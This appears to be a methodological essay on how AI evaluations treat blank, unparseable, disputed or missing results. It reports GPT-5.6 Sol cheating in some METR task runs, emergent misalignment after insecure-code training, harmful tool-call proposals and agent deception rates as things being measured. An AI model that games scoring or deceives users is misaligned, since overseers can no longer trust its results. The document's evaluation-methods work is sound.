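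The wording of a prompt can produce blank replies. CyberMetric's prompt specifies an answer format with the letter X as a placeholder for the model's choice. Foundation-Sec, a security model, returned nothing on 490 of 500 questions, and Gemma-4 copied the placeholder on 404. Foundation-Sec scored 1.0%, against a median of 91.9% for the unaffected models. Removing the placeholder restored valid responses. An evaluator who saw only the blank replies would naturally blame the model.

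Whether a reply counts as unparseable also depends on the parser. RedSage-Bench includes several ways of matching an answer, none of them marked as official. Primus-Merged often gave the correct letter and then kept writing, so it scored 0.3% when the whole reply had to match the key and 80.0% when only the beginning did. The stricter method measures whether a model can follow an output format, which none of the eight benchmarks was designed to test. The strict score might still be the relevant one for software that feeds a model's reply straight into another program.

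Berriche and colleagues distinguish faults by when they occur. If the fault comes after the model's reply, as with a strict parser, evaluators can rescore the stored replies and the comparison is exact. If it comes earlier, as with the stopping rule, no usable answer exists and evaluators have to generate new ones. In both cases they need the raw replies to find out what went wrong, because a file that contains only scores shows the same zero whether the request broke or the model answered incorrectly.

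The team's own scoring rule sensibly separates failures by cause. It counts empty and unparseable replies as wrong, but excludes cases from both the numerator and the denominator when the connection to the judge fails. The team also turned off the providers' content filters so that a question about malware wouldn't fail merely because of its subject. That suits a test of knowledge, but a test meant to predict what a customer will get should leave the filters on.

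### Rules in other published evaluations

The strictest rule, intention-to-treat analysis, comes from clinical trials. Researchers compare patients by the group they were assigned to, even if they stopped taking the drug. Dropping those patients could make a drug look better than it is, because people often stop when a drug isn't helping or makes them ill.

*Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) applies the same principle to AI agents that look for faults in banks' credit models. If an output is missing, invalid or unreviewed, every fault it should have reported counts as missed. Rates over the scored outputs are only descriptive. In the test set, the bank's ordinary automated checks don't report two of the seeded faults. If an agent finds one of these and returns an invalid output for the other, its miss rate is 0.0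 over the scored outputs and 0.5 over all of them.

It is easy to drop invalid outputs from a denominator by mistake. Version 0.6 of Ahmadi Achachlouei's own evaluation software left them out of the miss rate's denominator and still passed all 62 of its checks. An AI-assisted review found the defect before submission. The software has so far scored only scripted behaviour, not real agents, so it demonstrates how the rule works but not how often agents return invalid outputs.

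With intention-to-treat scoring, evaluators must still choose what value to give an unscorable case on each measure. Ahmadi Achachlouei also counts false alarms, which are harmless differences that the agent reports as faults. A blank output misses every fault but raises no false alarms, so it would get a perfect score on that measure unless evaluators assigned it a different one.

In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) asked 32 language models how much responsibility or blame characters in short stories deserve. They excluded invalid answers when computing accuracy, so the figure measures agreement with human judgements only when a model gives a usable answer. That fits their interest in how models reason about blame, provided that few answers are invalid.

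Yu and colleagues also compare how a model and human annotators rank the people within a story. For this comparison, they exclude the whole story if any answer is invalid, which increases the share of data lost. If a story has three people and the answer for each has an independent 5% chance of being invalid, about 14% of stories drop out.

Excluding responses can make a model look better than it is, even when the paper names the subset correctly. In the test by Kim and Jung, no correct option remains, so the right response is to abstain. Qwen3-8B abstained in 89.0% of its evaluation-eligible responses, the second-highest rate of nine models. But only 76.9% of its responses were eligible, so it abstained in about 68% of all responses and picked an invalid option in about 8%, while the remaining 23% were ineligible. Kim and Jung warn readers to interpret Qwen3-8B's rates together with its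 response quality. Putting the three shares in the main table would be even clearer.

Zou and Xu report format compliance separately from scorability in their mystery-story test. Of the 70 runs, 67 were scorable, but only 47 fully complied with the required output format. In 16 runs, other text surrounded the structured answer, and in five the structure was broken but a reader could still see which clues and characters the model had selected. A program that accepted only fully compliant replies would have lost 23 runs instead of three. Reporting both counts lets readers see that the models had much more trouble with the format than with producing a scorable answer.

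Some exclusions have nothing to do with the model's reply. *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) built a test from Japanese medical licensing exams and removed 93 questions that the health ministry had withdrawn or for which it had published no usable answer, leaving 12,484. No model can be scored on those questions, so counting them as failures would only lower every score. The same applies to the measure of faulty media in *WebCoderBench* when a page contains no media. If the page should have had a picture, a separate check on whether it meets the request should catch the omission.

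### Cheating and the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, summarises their ability as a time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, where length is how long a skilled person needs. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths and finding where it crosses 50%. In June 2026, METR published three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated in some of its runs.

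| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Exclude | about 71 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours |

The highest value is more than 20 times the lowest, although both come from the same runs. To see how this can happen, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks and succeeds honestly on three, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those runs are excluded (three of six), and 70% if cheating counts as success. Depending on the choice, the tasks lie beyond the model's time horizon, exactly at it or within it. If there are few longer tasks to show where the success rate falls, the 50% point depends on extending the curve past the data, and a modest change in the success rate can move it a long way.

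METR did not consider any of the three values robust. It has said that its current tasks can't reliably measure values above 16 hours, and two of the three are far above that. The third, 11.3 hours, is below that limit, but it is based on the assumption that every run with cheating would otherwise have failed. Some may not have, since a model can take a shortcut on a task it could have done properly. Excluding these runs instead means assuming that the model would have succeeded in them as often as it did on comparable tasks where it didn't cheat. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, excluding them makes the figure too high.

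Counting cheating as success measures how often a model can satisfy the scoring program by any means. This is different from doing the work, but it is still informative because finding an unintended route to a goal is a skill, and in a cybersecurity test an exploit can be hard to distinguish from a cheat. Of the three values, 11.3 hours is the most cautious for a claim about useful work, but the least cautious for a claim that the model is too weak to be dangerous. Publishing all three values at least shows how much the result depends on the treatment of cheating.

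Rerunning the tasks after closing the loopholes would give a better estimate of the time horizon than any rule for scoring the existing runs. It would require more resources, and evaluators would have to check the new runs for new kinds of cheating. Until then, evaluators should report the share of runs with cheating as a separate result alongside the time horizon.

### The coherence filter

Some filters remove outputs that are readable as text. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code and found that some of them then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. A judge rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and the researchers excluded answers with a coherence score below 50. This filter is reasonable because training can damage a model so badly that it produces nonsense, and a hostile phrase in the middle of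 nonsense is poor evidence of a hostile disposition.

The result is a conditional rate, the share of coherent answers that are harmful, rather than the share of all answers that are harmful. The difference matters when the filter removes different numbers of answers from two models, as in this invented comparison of 1,000 answers from each.

| Model | Coherent | Harmful and coherent | Share of coherent answers | Share of all answers |
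|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 120 | 20% | 12% |
| B | 900 | 135 | 15% | 13.5% |

Model A's coherent answers are harmful more often, but model B gives more coherent harmful answers per 1,000 questions. The rate among coherent answers better describes how a model behaves when it makes sense, while the rate over all answers is closer to what users would see. Neither rate measures how harmful the incoherent answers were.

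Training affects coherence as well as harmfulness, which complicates comparisons of a model before and after. If extra training turns borderline harmful answers into gibberish, the filter removes them, and the conditional rate may fall even though the model's disposition has not improved. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025), a later paper on the same effect, reports coherence as a separate result, with 99% for its improved models and 67% for earlier ones. The two denominators hardly differ at 99% coherence, but at 67% a conditional rate of 20% would be about 13% of all answers.

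The cut-off of 50 is a choice, so evaluators can rescore stored answers with cut-offs of, say, 30 and 70 and report whether the harmful share changes much. They should also read some excluded answers, since a judge could misclassify a strange but clearly malicious reply as incoherent.

### Fixing the rules before the run

Evaluators who choose a rule for unscorable cases after seeing the scores can pick the one that gives the result they hoped for, perhaps without noticing. In the following procedure, they make these choices before they see the scores.

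1. State the target quantity, and state whether the result will support a claim that the model can do something, that it can't, or that it rarely does. This determines which treatment of unscored cases is cautious.
2. Write down a rule for each of the seven reasons and the evidence that identifies it, such as an error code, a record that the reply hit its length limit, or a failed parse. Treat an unexplained blank reply as a possible fault in the evaluation until someone has looked at it.
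3. Try a few dozen cases with every model and read the raw output of each unscored case. Read some scored cases too, because a parser can find a letter in an error message. A capable model with a score near zero needs an explanation before the full run.
4. Allow reruns only for failures outside the model, with the same limit for every model, and keep the record of the original attempt. If the target quantity includes retries by the user, make those part of the test itself.
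5. Set a ceiling on the share of unscored cases. For a planned pilot with 24 agent outputs, Ahmadi Achachlouei will treat the study as infeasible if fewer than 20 are structurally complete.
6. Choose one main rate and name the alternatives to publish with it. If a fault discovered later forces a change, apply the new rule to all models and report the results under both.

For the 400 transcripts in the running example, evaluators might define the target in their plan as the share of runs in which the agent deceives its user. Under this plan, they rerun a run once if a server failure cut it off. If a run breaks off because the agent stopped working, they keep it in the denominator as a separate outcome and report that outcome's share next to the deception rate. They handle refusals the same way. If more than 10% of runs end without any message to the user, they stop and find out why before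 reading more transcripts. In the example, 40 of the 200 inspected transcripts (20%) ended this way, so the evaluators would have stopped.

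## Counting the labels that can be used

A complete, readable output can still lack a label that an evaluator can trust, as with the 40 transcripts in the running example on which the two readers disagreed. Labels are also unusable when the answer key is wrong, the judge never returned a verdict, or someone estimated a value that nobody had measured.

| Problem with the label | Test for a usable label | Counts to publish |
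|---|---|---|
| Wrong or ambiguous reference answer | Someone who hasn't seen the key reaches the same answer, and no other answer is defensible | Cases checked, corrected, removed and kept, with the version of the test |
| Annotators disagree | Independent annotators give the same label, or another annotator settles the dispute under a written rule | Agreed positives, agreed negatives and disputes, and how the disputes ended |
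| No verdict from the judge | The reply contains a permitted label for the right case | Verdicts requested, received, repaired and missing, for each judge and each tested model |
| Estimated label | Someone measured the value, or the usual error of the estimates is small enough for the claim | Measured and estimated labels within the range that the claim covers |

A label can pass its test and still be wrong, but evaluators who know how often a judge makes mistakes can correct the overall rate without knowing which labels are wrong.

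### FrontierMath before and after its correction

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours to solve. A model gets one point for each answer that matches the stored answer, so if the stored answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no point.

In an earlier analysis of how much of the benchmark models could solve, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. Excluding that 10% left 20% of the problems likely out of reach. According to a May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review later flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June, Epoch released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath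 Tier 4 (v2)* gives the counts, and the original totals can be calculated from them.

| | Original | Corrected | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The 42% counts corrected and removed problems together, 147 of 350. In Tier 4 alone, it is 19 of 50, or 38%. The earlier 2% was much lower because Epoch recorded errors as it came across them, so that figure was a minimum that depended on how hard anyone had looked. If Epoch had set aside 42% of the problems instead of 10%, it would have had no problems left to call out of reach.

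Scores from before and after the correction can't be compared directly. Suppose a model scored 20 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems (40%), all on problems that Epoch later left unchanged. Removing seven problems raises its score to 20 of 43, or 46.5%. If its old answers to eight of the 12 corrected problems match the new key, it has 28 of 43, or 65.1%, although the model hasn't changed. A score could also fall if a model had matched a wrong answer in the old key. And if the right answers to all 19 faulty problems had been marked wrong, a perfect mathematician could have scored no more than 62% on the original set.

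Two of the 43 problems are public, and Epoch normally reports scores on the private ones, so the denominator is 41 and each problem is worth 2.4 percentage points.

To compare an old model with a new one, evaluators need both scores on the corrected set. They can rescore stored answers if only the answer key changed, but if a question's wording changed, the model has to answer it again. Epoch has published second-version scores for some notable models. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a secondary account, reports that scores rose across the board and rankings stayed broadly similar. If that is right, the old benchmark ranked models more reliably than it measured how much mathematics they could do.

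### Estimated human times at METR

METR's time horizon depends on how long each task takes a skilled person, so that duration is a label. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, for most tasks, METR pays people to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

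*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used human runs for 148 of its 169 tasks and researchers' estimates for the other 21. The missing runs are concentrated among long tasks, which are expensive to time and which people often fail to finish. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January, the number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 (16%), compared with six of the 14 in the old suite (43%).

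The extra tasks narrowed the published uncertainty. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But these intervals don't include errors in the task lengths, and some of the added precision depends on lengths that nobody measured.

In March, METR (2026) compared estimates with measured times on tasks that had both. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task estimated at eight hours would probably take between two and 32. Single timed runs are also imprecise, with 80% within a factor of about three, but averaging several runs reduces that error.

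With errors of this size, the tasks with the longest estimates are probably shorter on average than their labels, because some really are that long and others are there only because someone guessed too high. A model that completes an overestimated task gets credit for a longer task than it did.

METR tried two ways of measuring the effect. Capping every task at eight hours lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by 10–15%. Some horizons stayed above eight hours, which suggests that the long horizons don't come only from a few large overestimates. The second method added more random error to the task lengths, measured how the time horizon changed, and extrapolated that trend back to zero error. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR puts the likely reduction for this model at 25–40% but is very unsure of it, because adding as much error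 as the data already contain sometimes changed nothing and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

For models before Opus 4.5, the same method found little effect on the 50% horizon. The caveat applies to claims about long tasks. METR observed whether a model completed each of the 31 tasks, but for 26 of them, the human completion time of at least eight hours is an estimate. Restricting a claim to the five tasks with measured times wouldn't help much, because each task would account for 20 percentage points of the success rate.

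Even a measured time is correct only for the people who were timed. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to fix real issues in METR's own code. Anyone who publishes a task length should therefore state who did the work and whether anyone timed it.

### Verdicts that never arrive

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students, then had the same models judge each piece of feedback as valid or invalid. About 18,000 of roughly 193,000 outputs (9.7%) got no label, counting each piece of feedback once per judge. Smaller models such as GPT-4o mini failed more often than larger ones such as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4.1, so the pooled percentage doesn't describe any particular judge's failure rate.

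Many of these judges had reached a verdict but misquoted the feedback, gave the line number in the wrong form, or invented a label such as "partially valid". Jain and colleagues matched near-identical text and standardised the labels, which reduced the missing share to 3.5%. Such repairs are sensible when the meaning is plain, as when a judge writes "incorrect" instead of "invalid". Changing "partially valid" to "valid" or "invalid" is closer to making a new judgement, so evaluators should count such cases separately.

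The repair made a large difference to a majority vote that counted feedback as valid only if at least eight of the 14 judges said so. If seven judges said "valid", one said "invalid" and six gave no verdict, the feedback counted as invalid. On the six models whose feedback people had also labelled, the repair cut the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback from 14.8 percentage points to 4.8.

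Jain and colleagues prefer a rule that marks feedback invalid if at least four judges reject it. This rule was much less sensitive to missing verdicts, and its largest error after the repair was 2.8 points. This is partly because it counts a missing verdict as no objection, which is usually the right guess when about 92.5% of the feedback is valid. In a test for deception, the equivalent rule would treat a transcript as honest when too few judges managed to assess it.

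Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, did not count missing verdicts as negatives. They altered the internal activations of language models and measured how often the models proposed harmful actions through software tools, such as filtering out job candidates from poor neighbourhoods. A program checked each response for a candidate tool call and counted responses without one as negatives. A judge model assessed the rest. If it refused or replied in an invalid format, the response stayed in the records without a label and did not count as safe. The team also did not resubmit malformed final verdicts in the hope of getting a different label.

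This treatment matters because only responses with a candidate call went to the judge, so every response with a missing verdict was suspicious. In one condition, 787 of Llama-3.1-8B's 800 responses had a label, and 547 of those (69.5%) were unsafe. Counting the 13 unlabelled responses as safe would have lowered the rate to 68.4%. The 787 include responses with no candidate call, so the 13 were probably unsafe more often than 69.5% of the time. An error of about one percentage point is small, but it makes the model look safer, and it would grow with the number of missing verdicts.

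Bonás and colleagues report the total, labelled and missing counts for each condition, along with bounds on how much the missing labels could change the results. To measure the effect of an intervention, they pair each response with the matching response from the unaltered model and use only pairs with both labels. For one intervention on Llama-3.1-8B, 777 of 800 pairs had both labels, and the rate fell by 26.5 points across those pairs. Subtracting the two published rates gives a fall of 26.7 points, because each rate has its own set of missing labels.

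### Keeping only the cases on which annotators agree

Dropping disputed cases keeps only the labels that two people agree on, but it also leaves an easier set of cases than the evaluation began with. Annotators agree most readily when the evidence is plain, such as an outright lie or an uneventful run, and they disagree over omissions that may or may not have misled the user. Models and judges both tend to do better on the easier cases. In the running example, if a third reader settled the 40 disputes and found deception in 20, the rate would be 38 of 160, or 23.8%, instead of 15%.

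The experiment by Jain and colleagues shows how strong this filter can be, although the annotators were models. The 14 judges unanimously accepted 58% of the valid feedback but unanimously rejected only 2% of the invalid feedback. No judge caught another 26% of the invalid feedback.

At these percentages, if 75 of 1,000 pieces of feedback were invalid, requiring unanimity would keep about 537 valid pieces and between two and 21 invalid ones. The number of invalid pieces is uncertain because some judges may have given no verdict on the ones that nobody caught. The true share of invalid feedback would fall from 7.5% to between 0.3% and 3.8%. The published share would be about 0.3% in any case, because the judges would have unanimously approved all the other pieces that remained. The filter would remove most of the difficult cases and leave wrong labels on most of those it kept.

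When the judgement is hard, keeping only the cases on which judges agree can remove most of the data. Bonás and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.5 assess 952 responses from Llama-3.1-70B that contained candidate calls, and the two judges disagreed on 58.9% of them. The estimated reduction in unsafe calls from one intervention ranged from 12.4 to 38.6 points depending on the judge. Reporting each judge's result is much more informative here than reporting one result for the cases on which they agreed.

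Raw agreement is easy to misread when the property is rare. The two readers in the running example agreed on 120 of 160 transcripts, or 75%, but 102 of those were agreed negatives. Of the 58 transcripts that at least one reader flagged, both flagged only 18. Cohen's kappa adjusts for agreement by chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It is about 0.31 here if each reader flagged half of the disputed transcripts. The three counts (18 agreed positives, 102 agreed negatives and 40 disputes) are more useful than either statistic, because anyone can use them to calculate the rate under other ways of settling the disputes.

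### Correcting for judge errors

When every case has a verdict but some verdicts are wrong, evaluators can work backwards from the judged rate. Write *q* for the observed rate, *p* for the true rate, *Se* for sensitivity and *Sp* for specificity. The earlier relation between the two rates then reads:

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives

q = (1 − Sp) + p × (Se + Sp − 1)

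and solving for *p* gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The judge in the earlier example has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, so an observed rate of 15% gives a corrected rate of 0.10 ÷ 0.75, or 13.3%.

If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the denominator is zero. Such a judge flags deceptive and honest cases equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about the rate. If the sum is only slightly above 1, the rate can be calculated, but a small change in how often the judge accepts cases changes the result a lot. The judges in the study by Jain and colleagues typically accepted over 96% of valid feedback and rejected under 25% of invalid feedback. If we take 0.96 as the sensitivity and 0.25 as the specificity, the denominator is 0.21. The corrected share of valid feedback is then 95.2% if the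 judge accepts 95% of a model's feedback, but 85.7% if it accepts 93%.

Rare properties are hard to measure even with a good judge. If 1% of transcripts are deceptive, the judge with a specificity of 0.95 flags 5.75% of them, and most of the flags are false. An evaluator who believed the specificity was 0.96 would calculate a true rate of 2.3%, more than double the real one. If the judge flagged only 3%, the formula would give −2.7% with the specificity set at 0.95. A negative result can occur by chance when the true rate is near zero, or it can mean that the judge wrongly flags a smaller share of honest transcripts than it did during calibration. Evaluators who replace a negative result with zero should report the negative value too.

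Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Suppose the 0.95 comes from 100 honest transcripts, of which the judge passed 95. An exact 95% interval for specificity is then about 0.887 to 0.984, and the corrected rate could be anywhere from 5% to 17% before allowing for any other source of error. More verdicts from the judge wouldn't narrow this range, but more transcripts labelled by people would. If the property is rare, evaluators may have to plant examples of it to measure sensitivity.

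The calibration cases must also resemble the cases under test. If evaluators calibrate only on transcripts with agreed labels, they will overestimate the judge's accuracy on disputed ones. The judge's error rates may also change from one tested model to another. Jain and colleagues assume that they don't, and call this a strong assumption. They fit the same equation to all 14 judges and 14 models, using human labels for some of the models. With no human labels, the largest error was 15.8 points, worse than a simple vote. With labels for five models, the average error on the sixth was 1.2 points. This is good evidence that calibration can work within one kind of task, though all the tests were on feedback about school programming exercises.

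### Bounds from several judges

Evaluators often know only that a judge is at least so good. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show what can be concluded from such minimum values:

(observed rate + minimum specificity − 1) ÷ minimum specificity ≤ true rate ≤ observed rate ÷ minimum sensitivity

Results below 0% are set to 0%, and results above 100% are set to 100%. If the judge flags 15% of transcripts, and its sensitivity is at least 0.80 and its specificity at least 0.95, the true rate is between 10.5% and 18.8%. It is 18.8% if every flag is right and sensitivity is only 0.80, and 10.5% if the judge misses no deceptive transcripts and specificity is only 0.95. Treating both minimums as exact values gives the earlier estimate of 13.3%.

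Each additional judge gives another range, and the true rate has to be in all of them. The figures for judges B and C below are invented.

| Judge | Share flagged | Minimum sensitivity | Minimum specificity | Range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 10.5% to 18.8% |
| B | 20% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 11.1% to 22.2% |
| C | 12% | 0.75 | 0.98 | 10.2% to 16.0% |
| All three | | | | 11.1% to 16.0% |

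This calculation doesn't require the judges to make their mistakes independently. Older methods estimate raters' error rates from how often the raters agree, without any true labels, but they usually assume independence. Language models share training data and tend to make the same mistakes. In the study by Jain and colleagues, 26% of the invalid feedback was missed by all 14 judges. If each judge had independently missed 80% of it, that figure would have been about 4%.

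Agreement among judges can't replace calibration, no matter how many judges there are. Chen and colleagues prove that, without outside information about the judges' accuracy, any set of verdicts is compatible with any true rate from 0% to 100%, because no one can tell from the votes alone whether they are related to the truth.

They also advise evaluators to store each judge's verdict under that judge's name instead of storing the number of votes. Two votes out of four are stronger evidence if they come from the two most reliable judges, and a vote count doesn't show which judges cast them. In their test on labelling toxic text with three models, calibrating each model separately gave a range roughly half as wide as calibrating the vote count.

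The minimum values should be lower confidence limits from a separate calibration sample, so that the range doesn't understate the uncertainty. If the judge flagged 80 of 100 deceptive transcripts and passed 95 of 100 honest ones, the lower limits are about 0.71 and 0.89, and the range for an observed rate of 15% widens to 4–21%. If the ranges from several judges don't overlap, at least one of the minimum values is wrong for the cases under test, and the evaluators need to recalibrate before they publish a rate.

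## Working out how far dropped cases could move the rate

Cases with no label need a different calculation from the bounds based on several judges, which deal with labels that may be wrong. In the running example, the reported rate of 15% (18 of 120) leaves out 80 of the 200 inspected transcripts.

Write *d* for the dropped share, *K* for the rate among the kept cases, and *D* for the rate that the dropped cases would have shown if someone had labelled them correctly. The true rate *T* for the whole set is the average of the two, weighted by size:

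T = (1 − d) × K + d × D

Subtracting this from *K* gives the error in the reported rate:

K − T = d × (K − D)

The error is the dropped share, *d*, times the rate among kept cases, *K*, minus the rate among dropped cases, *D*, or *d* × (*K* − *D*). In the example, *d* is 0.4 and *K* is 15%, so if 30% of the dropped transcripts are deceptive, the error is 0.4 × (15 − 30) = −6 points and the true rate is 21%. If 15% of them are deceptive, the reported rate is correct even though 40% of the cases are missing. If the evaluators had dropped only 2% of the cases, the error could not exceed two points even if every dropped case was deceptive. The evaluators know *d* and *K*, but they have to investigate *D* or make assumptions about it.

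### Why the labels are missing

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missingness by how it relates to the outcome.

Labels are "missing completely at random" when the reason they are missing has nothing to do with the case. A server that fails at arbitrary moments is as likely to lose an honest run as a deceptive one, so *D* and *K* differ only by chance. The labels for the 200 unread transcripts in the example are also missing completely at random, because the evaluators drew their sample at random.

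"Missing at random" is a confusing term because it means that recorded features explain which cases are missing. Suppose readers disagree more often about long transcripts, and long transcripts are more often deceptive, but among transcripts of the same length, the disputed ones are no more likely to be deceptive than the others. If evaluators drop the disputed transcripts, the deception rate among the rest is too low because too few of them are long. Evaluators can correct the rate because they know the length of every transcript, including the dropped ones.

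Labels are "missing not at random" when missingness depends on the outcome itself, even among cases with the same recorded features. A judge that refuses to assess the most harmful replies produces this pattern. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) gives two examples from outside AI. People with very low or very high earnings are the least likely to report them in surveys, and customers with extreme opinions are the most likely to leave reviews. In both examples, the two ends of the scale shift the average in opposite directions, so even the sign of the error is hard to guess.

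Evaluators can check whether labelled and unlabelled transcripts differ in length, but checking whether missingness also depends on deception would require the missing labels. Treating labels as missing at random is therefore an assumption that evaluators should justify.

### Worst-case limits

Without any assumption about why the labels are missing, *D* still has to lie between 0 and 1. Putting those two values into the formula for the true rate gives its worst-case limits:

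(1 − d) × K ≤ T ≤ (1 − d) × K + d

The lower limit on the rate treats all dropped cases as negative, and the upper limit treats them all as positive. The distance between the limits is *d*, the dropped share. For the 200 inspected transcripts, the limits are 18 of 200 (9%) and 98 of 200 (49%).

Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong derive the same limits for ratings, crediting the economist Charles Manski, and note that the observed data alone can't narrow them. For an average rating on a scale from 1 to *M*, the width is (M − 1) × d, so with 40% of ratings missing on a five-point scale, the range is 1.6 points.

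The range from 9% to 49% describes the inspected transcripts. A range for all the runs the model might produce must also allow for chance in the sample, which widens it to about 5% to 56%. Collecting more transcripts would shrink that extra margin, but if 40% of the new transcripts also lacked a label, the range would still be at least 40 points wide.

When few cases are dropped, the limits on the rate are narrow. In the condition from Bonás and colleagues' study where 13 of 800 responses had no label, the unsafe share of all 800 was between 68.4% and 70%, regardless of why the labels were missing.

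### Manski's argument and the objection to it

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, defends reporting such limits partly by arguing that conclusions from weak assumptions can win wide agreement, while those that need strong assumptions invite dispute. A reader who suspects that disputed transcripts are mostly deceptive has reason to reject the 15%, but not the range from 9% to 49%. Manski also argues that scientists should be honest about what they don't know if they want people to trust what they claim to know. He blames the usual practice on "the lure of incredible certitude": researchers are tempted to assume more than they can defend because the scientific community rewards strong, novel findings and the public wants simple answers.

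The usual objection is that the limits are too wide to act on. A developer deciding whether to release a model learns little from a range of 9% to 49%, and the rate would reach 49% only if every disputed transcript and every broken-off run were deceptive, which hardly anyone would believe. Manski acknowledges that many scientists prefer point estimates, and he quotes the philosopher Kyle Stanford's observation that most thinkers see no reason to believe as little as they can get away with rather than as much as the evidence entitles them to.

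The objection is a good reason to go beyond the limits, but not to skip them. Even wide limits settle some questions. If the developer required a deception rate below 5% in this set of transcripts, the model failed whatever the missing labels are. If the developer required a rate below 20%, the result depends on the dropped cases, and the developer should know that before reading a more precise estimate.

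The definition of the rate being estimated may also remove some of the uncertainty. If broken-off runs count as honest under that definition, only the 40 disputed transcripts are unresolved, and the upper limit falls from 49% to 29%.

### Ways to narrow the range

The most dependable way is to label a random sample of the dropped cases. Suppose the evaluators count broken-off runs as honest and randomly choose 20 of the 40 disputed transcripts for a third reader. If that reader finds deception in 10, there are now 28 known positives and 20 unresolved cases, so the worst-case limits are 14% and 24%. Because the 20 were chosen at random, the evaluators can also estimate that half of all 40 are deceptive, for a total rate of 19% with a 95% interval of 16% to 22%. This estimate doesn't depend on why the first two readers disagreed, but it assumes that the third reader is right.

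Weighting by recorded features doesn't require reading any more transcripts, but it relies on the missing-at-random assumption. Suppose half of the 200 transcripts are long, and the evaluators split their counts by length.

| Transcripts | Inspected | Labelled | Positive | Rate among labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Long | 100 | 40 | 14 | 35% |
| All | 200 | 120 | 18 | 15% |

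Each labelled short transcript stands for 100 ÷ 80 = 1.25 transcripts, and each labelled long one for 100 ÷ 40 = 2.5. The weighted number of positives is 4 × 1.25 + 14 × 2.5 = 40, which gives a rate of 20%. This corrects only for the shortage of labelled long transcripts. If the unlabelled long transcripts are deceptive more often than the labelled ones, 20% is still too low.

Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong also have a language model read the cases. The text of a customer-service dialogue survives even when the customer gives no rating, so the model can produce a measurement for every case. They assume that, among cases with the same true rating and recorded features, this measurement is unrelated to whether the customer submitted the rating. They don't assume that it is accurate. In tests on real dialogues with partly simulated data, using these measurements made the range about 89% narrower.

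Suppose the outcome is yes-or-no and, among the 120 transcripts with labels, a judge flags 80% of the deceptive ones and passes 95% of the honest ones. Under the assumption, it has the same error rates among the 80 without labels. If it flags 20 of those 80, or 25%, the correction for judge errors gives a true rate of (0.25 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.75, or about 27%. That is about 21 transcripts, and adding the 18 known positives brings the rate for all 200 to just under 20%. The assumption may well fail for disputed transcripts, because a judge probably misses more of the deception in them. The corrected rate would then be too low.

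When evaluators can't defend any of these assumptions, they can work out how many dropped cases would have to be positive to overturn their conclusion. Suppose they want to claim that fewer than 20% of the 200 inspected transcripts are deceptive. They already have 18 deceptive transcripts, so the claim fails if at least 22 of the 80 dropped transcripts are deceptive too, which would bring the total to 40. That is 27.5% of the dropped transcripts, less than twice the kept rate. One of the two readers had already flagged each of the 40 disputed transcripts, so 22 more positives is quite possible, and the evaluators shouldn't make the claim. They could safely claim that fewer than half of the inspected transcripts are deceptive, because the total would be only 98 even if all 80 dropped transcripts were deceptive.

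### Doubly robust estimation

Weighting by one feature is simple arithmetic. With many features, such as the topic, language and wording of a message, evaluators need a statistical model, which may be wrong. In *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*, Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025) study an established method that uses two models and still works if only one of them is right. They apply it to human ratings of conversations, where people often rate only some of the messages. The calculation has four steps.

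1. On a separate part of the data, fit one model that predicts the label from the recorded features and another that predicts the probability that a case gets a label.
2. Write down the predicted label for every remaining case, whether or not it has a real one.
3. For each labelled case, subtract the predicted label from the real one and divide the difference by the case's probability of getting a label.
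4. Add all the predictions and all the scaled differences, and divide by the number of cases.

As a formula, the estimate is the average over all cases of

predicted label + (real label − predicted label) ÷ probability of a label

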